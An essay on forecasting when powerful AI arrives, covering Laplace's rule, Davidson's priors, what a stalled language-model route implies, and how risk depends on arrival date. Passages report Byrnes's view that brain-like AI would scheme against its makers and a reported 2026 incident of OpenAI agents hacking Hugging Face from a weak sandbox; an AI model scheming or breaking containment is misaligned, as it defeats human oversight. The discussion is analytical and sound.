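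Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon give the simplest version of this update in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They model the arrival of AI as a weighted coin tossed once a year, with the weighting unknown. They count 56 years without AI since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which most people treat as the start of the field. The probability of 56 years without AI would be 1 in 10 to the power of 56 if the yearly chance of arrival were 90%, about 0.3% if it were 10%, 57% if it were 1%, and almost 100% if it were one in a million.

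The long wait therefore nearly rules out the high rates, but it gives us little basis for choosing between low ones, such as those at which AI should take two hundred years or two million. Muehlhauser and Salamon offered the model only as a way to get a starting estimate before looking at other evidence, and noted that a different starting date gives a different result.

In this model, five more years without dangerous AI would also be fairly weak evidence against a high rate of arrival. The chance of five such years in a row is 59% if the rate is 10% a year and 95% if it is 1%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 38%, which is a real drop but far from enough to rule it out.

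### Laplace's rule

To turn this into a forecast, we need to say how likely each possible rate was before the first trial. Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which leads to his rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). In effect, the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of failures doesn't imply that success is impossible.

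In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. He counted 64 years of failure from 1957 to 2020, which gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021. The chance falls slightly each year after that, and the total chance of AGI from 2021 to the end of 2036 is 20%.

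He then showed that the rule can't be right for AGI. Under the rule, the researchers at Dartmouth, who had no earlier trials to count, should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The 20% estimate for 2036 is also too high, because 64 failures only partly correct that absurd starting point.

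The rule also depends on the unit of time, a problem Sevilla and Erdil try to fix in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. If a trial is one month instead of one year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years becomes 99%. The choice of unit matters less as the record gets longer, and by 2020 months and years both give about a 20% chance by 2036. The unrealistic 50% chance on the first trial distorts the estimate more, and *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* also treats it as the more important fault. That paper proposes replacing the 50% with a figure drawn from comparable cases.

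### Davidson's correction

Davidson does the same for AGI, with two numbers in place of Laplace's fixed assumptions. The first, f, is the first-trial probability, or the chance of success that a sensible person would have given to the first year of research. The second, v, is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures change that opinion. Imagine that before 1956 we had already seen v successes, and enough failures to make successes a fraction f of the total. That makes v/f imaginary trials. After n real failures there are still v successes, now out of v/f + n trials. Dividing the successes by the trials gives the chance for the next year:

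yearly chance after n failures = 1 / (1/f + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which f is 1/2 and v is 1. Suppose f is instead 1/100 and v is still 1. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(100 + 64), or 1 in 164, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 9%. With Davidson's preferred f of 1/300, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364 and the chance by the end of 2036 is about 4%.

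A larger v means more confidence in the original estimate, so failures lower it less. Starting from 1/100, a hundred years of failure lower the yearly chance to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1, to 1/200 if v is 1, and to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson thought the estimate fell far too much when v was 0.1. Fifty years of failure would lower it to 1/600, although that much failure isn't very surprising if the yearly chance was 1%. He thought the estimate fell too little when v was 10, because a century of failure is somewhat surprising at that rate (the probability is about 37%). He settled on values between 0.5 and 1.

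The choice of f matters much more, and Davidson admits that it is highly subjective. He looked for comparable cases. Scientific fields often reach very ambitious goals within decades, and the 11 successes he listed took a median of 75 years. This suggests that f shouldn't be tiny, although the list leaves out fields that failed. However, inventions that transform work and society are very rare. He counted only two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and concluded that f should be below about 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures, which he considered the least informative comparison, have roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He settled on a range for f from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

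The lower f is, the less a failure should change it. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she arrived thinking the chance of rain on any day was 1 in 2, she should now think it is 1 in 12. If she arrived thinking it was 1 in 50, she should now think it is 1 in 60. People who always considered AGI extremely difficult can't treat another missed date as strong support for their view, because a miss was nearly certain on that view. Davidson finds that the failures up to 2020 are a good reason not to put the chance of AGI by 2036 much above 15%, but can't by themselves justify putting it below 5%. A lower figure would need other evidence or an initial belief that AGI would take centuries.

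The method also separates two effects that people often confuse. A missed date lowers the yearly chance of AGI, and it leaves fewer years in the forecast period. When Davidson assumed that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2028, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 roughly halved because half of the sixteen years had gone. With f at 1/300, the yearly chance fell only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 372. The formula gives 2.1% for the eight years after 2028, almost exactly what it gave for the eight years before.

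In the basic form of this model, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, so Davidson also gave some weight to the possibility that it never will. Suppose that weight was 10% in 1956. With f at 1/300, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 82% if AGI is possible and 100% if it isn't, so the probability that AGI is impossible rises from 10% to 12%. The chance that AGI ever arrives falls from 90% to 88%, and the chance that it arrives in the next year falls from 0.30% to 0.24%. Unlike in the orderly desk search, both chances fall, but only slightly.

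### Whether a "first trial" means anything

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, notes that the results depend heavily on f. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the guide called any conclusions from the model worthless. The reader accepted that, at this level of abstraction, research can be treated as a series of attempts, but argued that the odds of success can't be the same each time. The earliest attempts at any invention have practically no chance and later ones have little more, until the necessary knowledge and materials come together and success becomes almost inevitable. On this view, there is no clear-cut "first trial", and even if there were, we could infer nothing about later trials from its probability.

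Another reader replied that a good deal of innovation is a lottery. Edison tried thousands of filaments for his light bulb, and he could have found the one that worked early or late. The critic answered that Edison arrived late in the light bulb's development. Ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing one. By Edison's time dozens of working designs already existed, and his was a cheaper, longer-lasting improvement.

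The critic has the stronger argument about the light bulb, since the lottery covers only the last stretch. But Davidson had anticipated the general point. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that the yearly chance starts near zero and rises. He set them up to give the same chance of AGI within a century as the simple model. After about fifty years, the yearly chances in the two kinds of model were within a factor of two of each other, because the stepwise models include no information about how many steps are left, and there may be only one.

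That defence works only for someone who doesn't look at the technology. Someone who examines current AI systems should put next year's chance below the formula's figure if they find several essential abilities missing, and well above it if they find nearly all of them in place. Davidson deliberately left out this evidence, which he says will be the most important kind for some people. His percentages also predate ChatGPT. They are useful for judging how much a run of failures should count, but not as a forecast for today.

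The critic's argument can also raise the estimated chance of AGI. If success is practically impossible until certain conditions exist, failures before then are no evidence about what happens afterwards. Davidson considers counting failures only from 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19% for someone who thought AGI fairly easy, with f at 1/50, but leaves it at 1.5% for someone with f at 1/1,000.

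### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which a whole industry works on a problem should count for more than a year in which a handful of people do. This mattered when Davidson tried a starting date of 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting every year equally from then lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%, mostly because the count included thousands of years in which almost nobody invented anything. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, everything before 1956 came to only 139 trials, and the chance rose back to about 3%.

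He then counted research effort directly. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4% a year through much of the twentieth century, so he treated 4% growth as one ordinary trial a year. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, which made nearly three trials a year. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting the computing power used to train the largest systems raised it to 15%. He used percentage growth because each additional researcher adds less than the one before, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts the same as going from 100 to 200.

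Rapid growth in AI means more trials in the coming years, which raises the chance that dangerous AI will arrive soon. But if those trials fail, the larger number of failures should lower our estimate of the chance that it will arrive later by more than a quiet decade would.

Five years without dangerous AI are stronger evidence against it if computing power grew quickly during those years. Suppose nobody knows how much computing power it would take to train a dangerous system. A forecaster gives each of the next eight tenfold increases a 10% chance of being the one that is enough, and leaves a 20% chance that none of them will be. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold every year, five years cover about three and a half tenfold increases. If no dangerous system appears in that time, the long-run chance of one falls from 80% to 69%. If computing power grows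 by only 1.3 times a year, five years cover little more than half of one tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and the long-run chance falls only to 79%.

The chance of later success also depends on how fast the search continues. After the five boom years, each remaining drawer has a 15% chance instead of 10%. If computing power kept growing fivefold a year, the chance of success in the sixth year would be about 11%, compared with about 7% in the first. If the disappointment instead scared off investors and growth slowed to 1.3 times a year, the sixth year would cover only about a ninth of a drawer. Its chance of success would then be less than 2%, about a sixth of what it would have been without the slowdown, despite the higher chance per drawer.

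A missed promise can make powerful AI less likely in the next few years in two ways. It can be evidence that the remaining research approaches are unpromising, or it can slow research by reducing funding. The second effect is reversible. If funding returns, so does most of the short-run chance of powerful AI, and the untried approaches are as likely to work as they were before the pause. Governments that had relaxed because progress was slow would then have to react to a change in spending, which can happen much faster than a change in scientific knowledge.

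The sixfold figure is probably too high, because researchers also find ways to do more with the same computing power. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis of an image-recognition task, in which the computing power needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 each year. If improvements like that continued through the slowdown, the yearly chance would fall by a factor of about 2.7 instead of six. They might not continue at full speed, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The calculation also assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power is equally likely to be the one that is enough. Someone who thought the first two or three were by far the most likely would have more reason to lower their estimate after the boom failed, like the forecaster who had put 50% on the first five years.

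Measuring how much a boom has tested is harder than these examples suggest. Spending is a poor measure because five companies that train similar systems may all be testing the same possibility. A boom can also end before developers have tried what a forecast assumed. If the forecast assumed a hundredfold increase in computing power and developers managed only a tenfold increase, the second tenfold increase remains untested, so the missed date is weaker evidence than it seems. These tests also cover only one way of building AI, and investors who abandon it may fund work on another.

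## Judging the failure of one technical route when others remain

Most of the money in AI now goes into large language models, so the next big disappointment will probably be with them. If they stall well short of human ability, people will have learned a lot about one route to powerful AI. How much they will have learned about the other routes depends on why the models stalled. A shortage of training text would mainly hurt language models, whereas a gap in our basic understanding of intelligence could block every route.

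### A calculation with two routes

Suppose there are two routes, A and B, and someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an obstacle blocks both for the whole period they care about. Without the obstacle, A has a 60% chance of working and B, independently, has a 50% chance. Out of 100 possible futures, 20 contain the obstacle and neither route works. In the other 80, A works in 48, and B works in 16 of the 32 where A fails. At least one route therefore works in 64 of the 100 futures.

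When A fails, 52 futures remain, 20 with the obstacle and 32 in which A failed for reasons specific to A. The chance of the obstacle rises from 20% to 20 in 52, or 38%. B works in 16 of the 52, or 31%.

The chance of powerful AI has fallen from 64% to 31%, mostly because A has failed. B had a 40% chance from the start, so the total would have dropped to 40% even if A's failure had revealed nothing about B. It dropped further, to 31%, because A's failure is evidence that something may be blocking both routes. If no such obstacle were possible, the total would have fallen from 80% to 50%, and B's own chance would have stayed at 50%.

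| Initial chance of an obstacle to every route | At least one route works | B works, before A fails | B works, after A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 64% | 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 14% |

These figures assume that we know A failed but not why, and the reason can matter more than the failure itself. Suppose engineers find evidence that is three times as likely if A's own design caused the failure as if a common obstacle did. The chance that B works then goes back up to 41%, about where it began. If the evidence points just as strongly to a common obstacle, the chance falls to 17%.

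Matter can produce general intelligence, as it does in human brains, so the obstacle must be something that keeps people from building it artificially within the period, such as a missing idea or the cost of computing. Someone who extends the period should usually lower the 20%.

### Who expects language models to fall short

Three well-known critics expect LLMs to fall short, and they draw very different conclusions about the danger.

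Gary Marcus, the critic who told Piper that superintelligence was possible by another route, wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was "a better ladder" that wouldn't necessarily reach the moon. He favours "neurosymbolic" systems, in which neural networks recognise patterns and rule-based programs plan and reason.

Progress in 2026 tested Marcus's view, but the outcome is unclear. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts AI systems in unfamiliar puzzle environments, and 99% with different supporting software. The test's organisers observed that the system wrote compact symbolic models of the environments while working through them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found this extraordinarily vindicating after campaigning for such models for nearly a decade, though he added that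 nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. A speaker in a World Science Festival interview goes further, crediting most of the last few years' progress to the classical software that developers wrap around language models rather than to scale.

A believer in language models could just as well claim Astra as a success. Who gets the credit hardly matters to the case for AI risk. Piper had already found it hard to tell Marcus's expectations from those of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who takes the danger seriously. Cotra thinks a language model might power a future system as an engine powers a car, with a lot of other machinery around it. If language models "fail" only because they need such machinery, that is no reason to expect powerful AI much later.

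In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the more extreme warnings. He was answering Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who had warned that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus doesn't think machines are trying to take over or will be soon. He calls superintelligence "presumably true eventually", but says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how it would lead to every human's death. He also blames a decade of such warnings for making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

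Still, Astra left Marcus less confident about what new risks might appear, and he doubted that the world was ready. At the end of September, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he called for more than voluntary measures by the companies. His doubts about language models are a reason to expect superintelligence later, but he doesn't treat them as a reason to leave AI unregulated.

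Yann LeCun doubts both the language-model route and the danger. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. In March 2026, The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reported his view that language models will become more useful, especially for writing code, but won't lead to human-level intelligence. He sounded a little less absolute by June, allowing in Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". His company has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which learn from cameras, robots and other sensors, predict what will happen next and choose actions accordingly. He hopes they will lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", but not next year.

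In his latest statement on the danger, LeCun told Forlini (2026) in October that he wasn't worried at all about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He was equally unconcerned that in July OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He thinks the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked of them, and that better-designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, would have prevented the hack.

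LeCun's two doubts don't support each other. If he is right about language models, his own route becomes more important, and he is trying to build systems that plan and anticipate the results of their actions, which is the kind of system Carlsmith's argument is about. LeCun's lack of worry therefore has to rest on the separate claim that engineers can keep such systems under control. AMI says its systems will be controllable and safe, but as of March it had given no date for its first world model. A "totally preventable" accident also still happened at one of the best-funded companies in the field. LeCun has a rival product to sell, which is another reason to examine his arguments instead of relying on his confidence.

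### Byrnes's more dangerous alternative

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, agrees with LeCun that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, but he draws almost the opposite conclusion. In two 2025 essays, he argued that the human cortex runs a powerful and fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet worked out. Its design has to fit in our genome, yet it enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. He expects someone to discover the method, or something like it, probably within 5 to 25 years.

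Byrnes thinks a brain-like system could lead to superintelligence with very little warning. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, so it would look unimpressive for a long time, and by the time it could do valuable work it would have overcome most of the difficulties. Byrnes guesses that reaching superintelligence from there would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, over at most two calendar years. Training might need a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that, so rules aimed at a handful of companies with giant data centres would miss most of them.

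In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that such a system would also be harder to control. Unless there is a conceptual breakthrough, he expects it to scheme against its makers and pursue its goals without caring whether people live or die. So the limits of language models don't reassure him.

Byrnes's confidence that language models will fall short looks weaker than it did in 2025. He expected them to remain research aids, like programming tools and search engines. He also used the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, as an example of a question that might have an elegant answer and still go unsolved for a long time. In late November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved it. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.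 If that report holds up, it counts against classing these models with search engines. Byrnes still described brain-like AI as a separate, undiscovered approach when he revised his introduction to the subject in June 2026.

Progress like this also means the routes aren't independent. Language models might stall below human ability and still be good enough at research to find the approach that replaces them. Byrnes doubts this will happen, but says it would make little difference to him, because he worries about what happens after the discovery.

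One reader of his essays drew a more cheerful conclusion. This reader argued that people expect powerful AI soon only because language models have succeeded, and that neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its method. If language models fizzle out, that should come as "a big sigh of relief". Another reader answered that computing has recently become cheap enough to try many other ideas. A training run that uses about as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime costs roughly $200,000, and may cost $30,000 in five years. Even so, this reader wouldn't go above about 25% for AGI within ten years on the basis of cheap computing alone. The first reader seems right that a failure of language models should make powerful AI less likely in the next few years, but a 25% chance within a decade is too high to justify a big sigh of relief.

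The failure of one route can raise the overall risk if the remaining route is more dangerous. In the two-route example, suppose A is language models, with a 5% chance of catastrophe if they succeed, and B is brain-like AI, with a 20% chance. Both numbers are invented. Suppose also that if both routes would work, A arrives first and settles the outcome. Before A fails, the overall risk is 48% × 5% plus 16% × 20%, or 5.6%. After A fails, it is 31% × 20%, or about 6.2%, even though the chance of powerful AI has roughly halved.

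In this example, that happens only if B is more than three and a quarter times as dangerous as A. If the two were equally dangerous, A's failure would cut the risk by about half. Most people who find the failure of language models reassuring are assuming that the routes are about equally dangerous, or haven't considered the other routes. Byrnes hasn't shown that his route is several times as dangerous, since nobody has built AI that way, but there is no better evidence that the routes are equally dangerous.

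### Which causes other routes would share

Critics have proposed many reasons why language models might stall, and some of them would affect other routes much more than others.

| Why language models might stall | Would other routes have the same problem? |
|---|---|
| Developers run out of human writing to train on | Not if they learn from sensors or from their own trial and error |
| Imitation brings a model up to human knowledge but little further | Not if they don't depend on imitation |
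| Models don't build up lasting memories from new experience | Not if, like the brain, they keep learning as they work |
| Text gives too poor a picture of the physical world | Not for world models, if those work as LeCun hopes |
| Neural networks are unreliable at long, exact plans | Not for hybrids with a classical planner, but perhaps for world models |
| Chips or electricity cost too much | Yes, if they need enormous training runs. Byrnes's route would not |
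| Nobody can score success on long, open-ended tasks | Yes, if they learn from rewards |
| Nobody knows how to learn a new field from a few examples | Yes, until someone finds out |
| Investors leave or governments restrict research | Yes, for most of them, although the money can come back |

The first five are mostly faults of language models, and Marcus, LeCun and Byrnes rely heavily on them. Someone who thinks language models failed for one of these reasons should keep most of their confidence in the other routes, but they should lose much more of it if they blame one of the last four. An investor who says both that language models were always a dead end and that powerful AI is now a fantasy is mixing the two diagnoses.

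The same symptom can have several causes. An AI agent may give up halfway through a month-long project because its memory is poor, which another design could fix, or because there is no good way to reward month-long work, which would be a problem for most designs. Comparing existing designs also gives ambiguous evidence. Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and these roughly match it without doing much better. One of Byrnes's readers took this as a sign that the architecture matters little and most gains come from scale. Another pointed out that the designs may share a limit because they all belong to the same general approach. We could find out which reader is right only by testing a quite different approach.

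### Neural networks, abandoned and revived

The history of neural networks shows that a route's failure can be misleading. In 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a simple neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to develop into a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

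Eleven years later, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, in which they proved that networks with one layer of adjustable weights could not do certain tasks. Such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. No choice of weights makes it output "yes" only when exactly one of two switches is on. The threshold can't be negative, or the network would output "yes" with both switches off. Each switch's weight must pass the threshold by itself, so the two weights together pass it too, and the network also outputs "yes" when both switches are on.

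The proof was correct, but it applied to one design. A network with an extra layer in the middle handles the two switches easily. Minsky and Papert knew about such networks but suspected that they would be no better in any interesting way, and no method for training them was widely known. Partly for these reasons, interest in neural networks shrank. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a training method that worked. Neural networks remained a minority interest until 2012, when Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. They had trained their network on 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. Today's language models descend from that work.

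Critics in 1970 who said that neural networks would not produce thinking machines any time soon were right for more than forty years, but those who said the approach was finished were wrong and claimed more than the proof showed. One problem was specific to networks with one layer, and a new design and training method solved it. The other, a shortage of computing power and data, also held back other kinds of AI and took longer to solve. Neural networks could not succeed until both problems were solved.

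The same history suggests that "A fails" in the calculation should usually mean "A fails for now". If language models stall in 2027, somebody may find the missing piece in 2045, and the abandoned route may be the one that works.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Physicists took much less time to reverse a similar judgement. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He had good evidence for this from the experiments of the time, in which physicists split atoms by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so very few protons hit a nucleus, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

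In London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech. Within days, by his later account, he thought of a way round the problem while waiting to cross a street. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before in Rutherford's laboratory, have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split atom could split two more, and the reaction would sustain itself.

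Rutherford had concluded that every route would fail because one had, although electric repulsion, which caused the failure, affects only charged particles. But in 1933 Szilard had only an idea. He didn't know which element would work and spent years testing the wrong ones. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping one of his patents secret, that there was no longer any point in maintaining it. That same month, chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that neutrons split uranium, and four years later a team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction.

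We remember Szilard and Rosenblatt because their routes eventually worked, so both stories are subject to survivorship bias. Inventors of perpetual motion machines also blamed each failure on a particular design and moved on to the next, but the conservation of energy rules out every such machine. No comparable law is known to rule out artificial intelligence, though the different routes to it could still share an obstacle that lasts for fifty years.

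### What a live alternative should show

Sceptics can fairly object that "another route may appear" can be used to excuse any failure, which would make the argument impossible to disprove. If language models stall, believers will point to world models, and if those stall, they will point to something else.

The two-route calculation already limits how far pointing to B can excuse A's failure. B started with a 40% chance, and A's failure could only lower it or, with a very favourable diagnosis, raise it towards 50%. Someone who gave brain-like AI a 5% chance while language models were doing well can't justify raising it to 60% just because they stall. A partial exception is that a failure may free money and researchers for other work. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that the excitement about language models set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years. If so, their failure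 could speed up the alternatives, unless the bust cuts off funding for all AI research.

It is better if supporters of an alternative route offer evidence for it before they need it to excuse a failure. The most useful evidence is a task that the alternative does well and the stalled route does badly, together with an explanation of the difference. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes an experiment at Tufts University with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces one at a time. A hybrid of a neural network and a classical planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best of the language models extended to control robots. On a four-block version that none of the systems had seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

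That is real evidence, and it bears directly on unreliable planning, one of the causes in the table. But any computing student can solve the puzzle with a few lines of classical code, so the planner had a big advantage. To count as a viable route to powerful AI, the hybrid would have to keep its lead on messier tasks, where nobody could write down the rules in advance. A series of such results that improved with more research effort would justify giving this route a substantial probability of success.

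LeCun's company AMI, which is developing world models, has a billion dollars and a team from leading laboratories, so it has the resources to produce evidence like that. The funding doesn't show that the route works, only that investors think it is worth trying, but it does mean there will be results to check. If AMI names a task that its systems should handle better than language models by a certain year, and they don't, outsiders can lower their estimate of that route's chances too. Without such a prediction, supporters of world models shouldn't cite them as the reason why a failure elsewhere doesn't matter.

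Byrnes's route is the hardest to judge because he predicts that it will show almost nothing until shortly before it succeeds. Its lack of results is therefore very weak evidence against it and no evidence for it. Szilard's chain reaction was in much the same position in 1933, when he could explain why the known obstacle didn't apply but had nothing to demonstrate. Anyone who demanded a demonstration would have ignored him until 1939. It is sensible to give undiscovered routes a modest chance each year, set before any particular product fails, and to lower that chance slowly as years pass without a discovery, as in Davidson's method. A disappointing language model should hardly change that chance unless it disappointed for a reason that would also apply to a brain-like system.

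## Working out how the danger depends on the date of arrival

A missed date changes the chance that powerful AI arrives in each future period. To find out what it does to the chance of a catastrophe, multiply each of those chances by the conditional risk for the same period and add up the results. With three periods, the sum is:

total risk = p1 × c1 + p2 × c2 + p3 × c3

Each p is the chance that powerful AI arrives in that period, and each c is the risk if it arrives then. Futures in which it never arrives add nothing. An arrival in 2045 could be much more or less dangerous than one in 2028, because the world would be different and the kinds of machine might be too. Using one figure for c throughout, like the 8% that Carlsmith's estimates imply, would ignore that possibility.

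### Three patterns

Suppose someone gives powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, 30% in the 2030s and 20% later, and a 20% chance of never arriving. The table shows the total risk under three invented assumptions about the risk if AI arrives in each period.

| Conditional risk before 2030, in the 2030s, and later | Total risk at the start | Total risk if nothing arrives before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
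| Falls: 20%, 10%, 5% | 10% | 5.7% |
| Stays the same: 15%, 15%, 15% | 12% | 10.7% |
| Rises: 10%, 15%, 20% | 11.5% | 12.1% |

In the first row, arrival before 2030 contributes 30% × 20%, or 6 of the original 10 percentage points. If nothing arrives by then, those 6 points disappear. The chance of arrival in the 2030s rises to 30 in 70, or 43%, and the chance of a later arrival rises to 20 in 70, or 29%. The new total is 43% × 10% plus 29% × 5%, or 5.7%.

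So even if three people agree completely about timelines, the same missed deadline can be a reason for one to worry much less, another slightly less and the third slightly more.

If a period passes without powerful AI arriving, the total risk rises if the conditional risk for that period was lower than the total, and falls if it was higher. This is because the total is an average over all the futures that the forecaster considers possible, including those without powerful AI, so ruling out futures that were safer than average raises it. In the last row, arrival before 2030 carried a 10% risk when the total was 11.5%, so the total went up.

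The danger has to grow a lot for this to happen. With a 10% conditional risk before 2030 and the same arrival chances, the conditional risk after 2030 must average more than 14%. For someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that powerful AI never arrives, it must average more than 23%. Anyone who claims that a missed date has made the world more dangerous therefore needs to be fairly sure that powerful AI will still arrive and that it will be much more dangerous when it does.

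Few forecasters publish separate risk estimates for each period in which AGI might arrive. One did so in *Forecasting thread*, a discussion that began before 2025. This forecaster put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 60% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 55% if it arrived in the 2030s, 50% in the 2040s or 2050s, and 45% after that. These figures are rough translations of intuitions, and are far higher than Carlsmith's. They imply a total risk of about 50.5%, which falls only to 49.5% if AGI doesn't arrive before 2030. The forecaster thinks delay helps a little, but is so sure AGI will eventually arrive that a missed date hardly changes the total.

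### Why a later arrival might be safer

The main argument that the danger falls the later AI arrives is that the world is badly prepared now. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord thinks that if transformative AI came within two years, it would probably come roughly as in *AI 2027*, with a company recklessly starting a process in which AI improves itself. The president, the leading companies, the main technologies and the level of preparation would probably be the same as today.

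More time allows for work that can't be hurried, such as building a research field. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Such fields grow because the first researchers train others, so the second five years can add much more than the first.

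More time before dangerous AI arrives also gives people more experience with weaker systems. The forecaster in the *Forecasting thread* expected a longer wait to bring more warning shots, meaning accidents bad enough to alarm people without being catastrophic. Extra time may be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, because researchers can then test their methods on a nearly dangerous system instead of guessing ten years ahead what it will be like.

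These benefits don't come automatically with time. Suppose someone expected the falling pattern, but 2030 comes without powerful AI, and governments and funders treat that as a reason to stop preparing. The conditional risk then stays at 20% instead of falling to 10% and then 5%, and the total risk is now 14.3%, well above the 10% at the start. So if a later arrival is safer because people will have kept preparing, a delay doesn't justify relaxing.

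### Why a later arrival might be more dangerous

If powerful AI is late because researchers lack a crucial idea, manufacturers will keep making chips in the meantime. Whoever finds the idea could then run it immediately on an enormous stock of hardware, leaving people little time between the first worrying system and very powerful ones. If AI is late because computing power is scarce, there will be no such stock, and progress should be more gradual. So the reason AI is late affects how dangerous it would be if it arrived, as well as how likely it is to arrive.

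Cheaper computing also lets in more developers, which makes it much harder for a regulator to supervise them all. If the price of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year, a training run that would have cost $10 billion will cost about $280 million after ten years, which many more companies and governments could afford. Byrnes's brain-like AI is an extreme version of this worry.

The technology may change too. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models or transformers. If the next nine years bring as big a change, much of today's safety research could be wasted. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning, for instance, would be useless for a system that doesn't write its reasoning down.

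Ord also expects different people to be in charge. A burst bubble might ruin the companies that lead now. By 2035 American export controls will have given China 13 years of extra incentive to build its own chip industry, and China might have invaded Taiwan, the West's biggest source of chips. Countries and companies could find it harder to cooperate if the new leaders don't take the control problem seriously. One participant in the discussion of conditional risks imagined an accident that leads governments to ban AI for 15 years, until North Korea builds it with cheaper hardware.

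Political support could rise or fall. Missed dates may discredit the people who warn about AI, as Ord fears. But he also thinks increasingly powerful AI could push unemployment into double figures by 2035, which might make voters much keener on regulation than they are now.

A delay of a few years probably reduces the conditional risk, provided that people keep preparing. The methods and the leading companies would be much the same, so most of the safety research would still apply, and hardware would have less time to accumulate than in a longer delay. The effect of a twenty-year delay is harder to judge, because institutions and safety research could be far better by then but might have been built for a different technology.

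A high risk if AI arrives in a given period doesn't mean that work aimed at that period does the most good. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) treats risk and impact as separate questions, and uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives on a given timeline.

### The argument that AI will spread slowly

So far the sum has treated powerful AI as arriving at a particular time, with the world either ready or not. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI will transform society over decades and that people will be able to adapt along the way. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

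They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Each stage can only go so fast, and speeding up the first doesn't remove the limits on the others.

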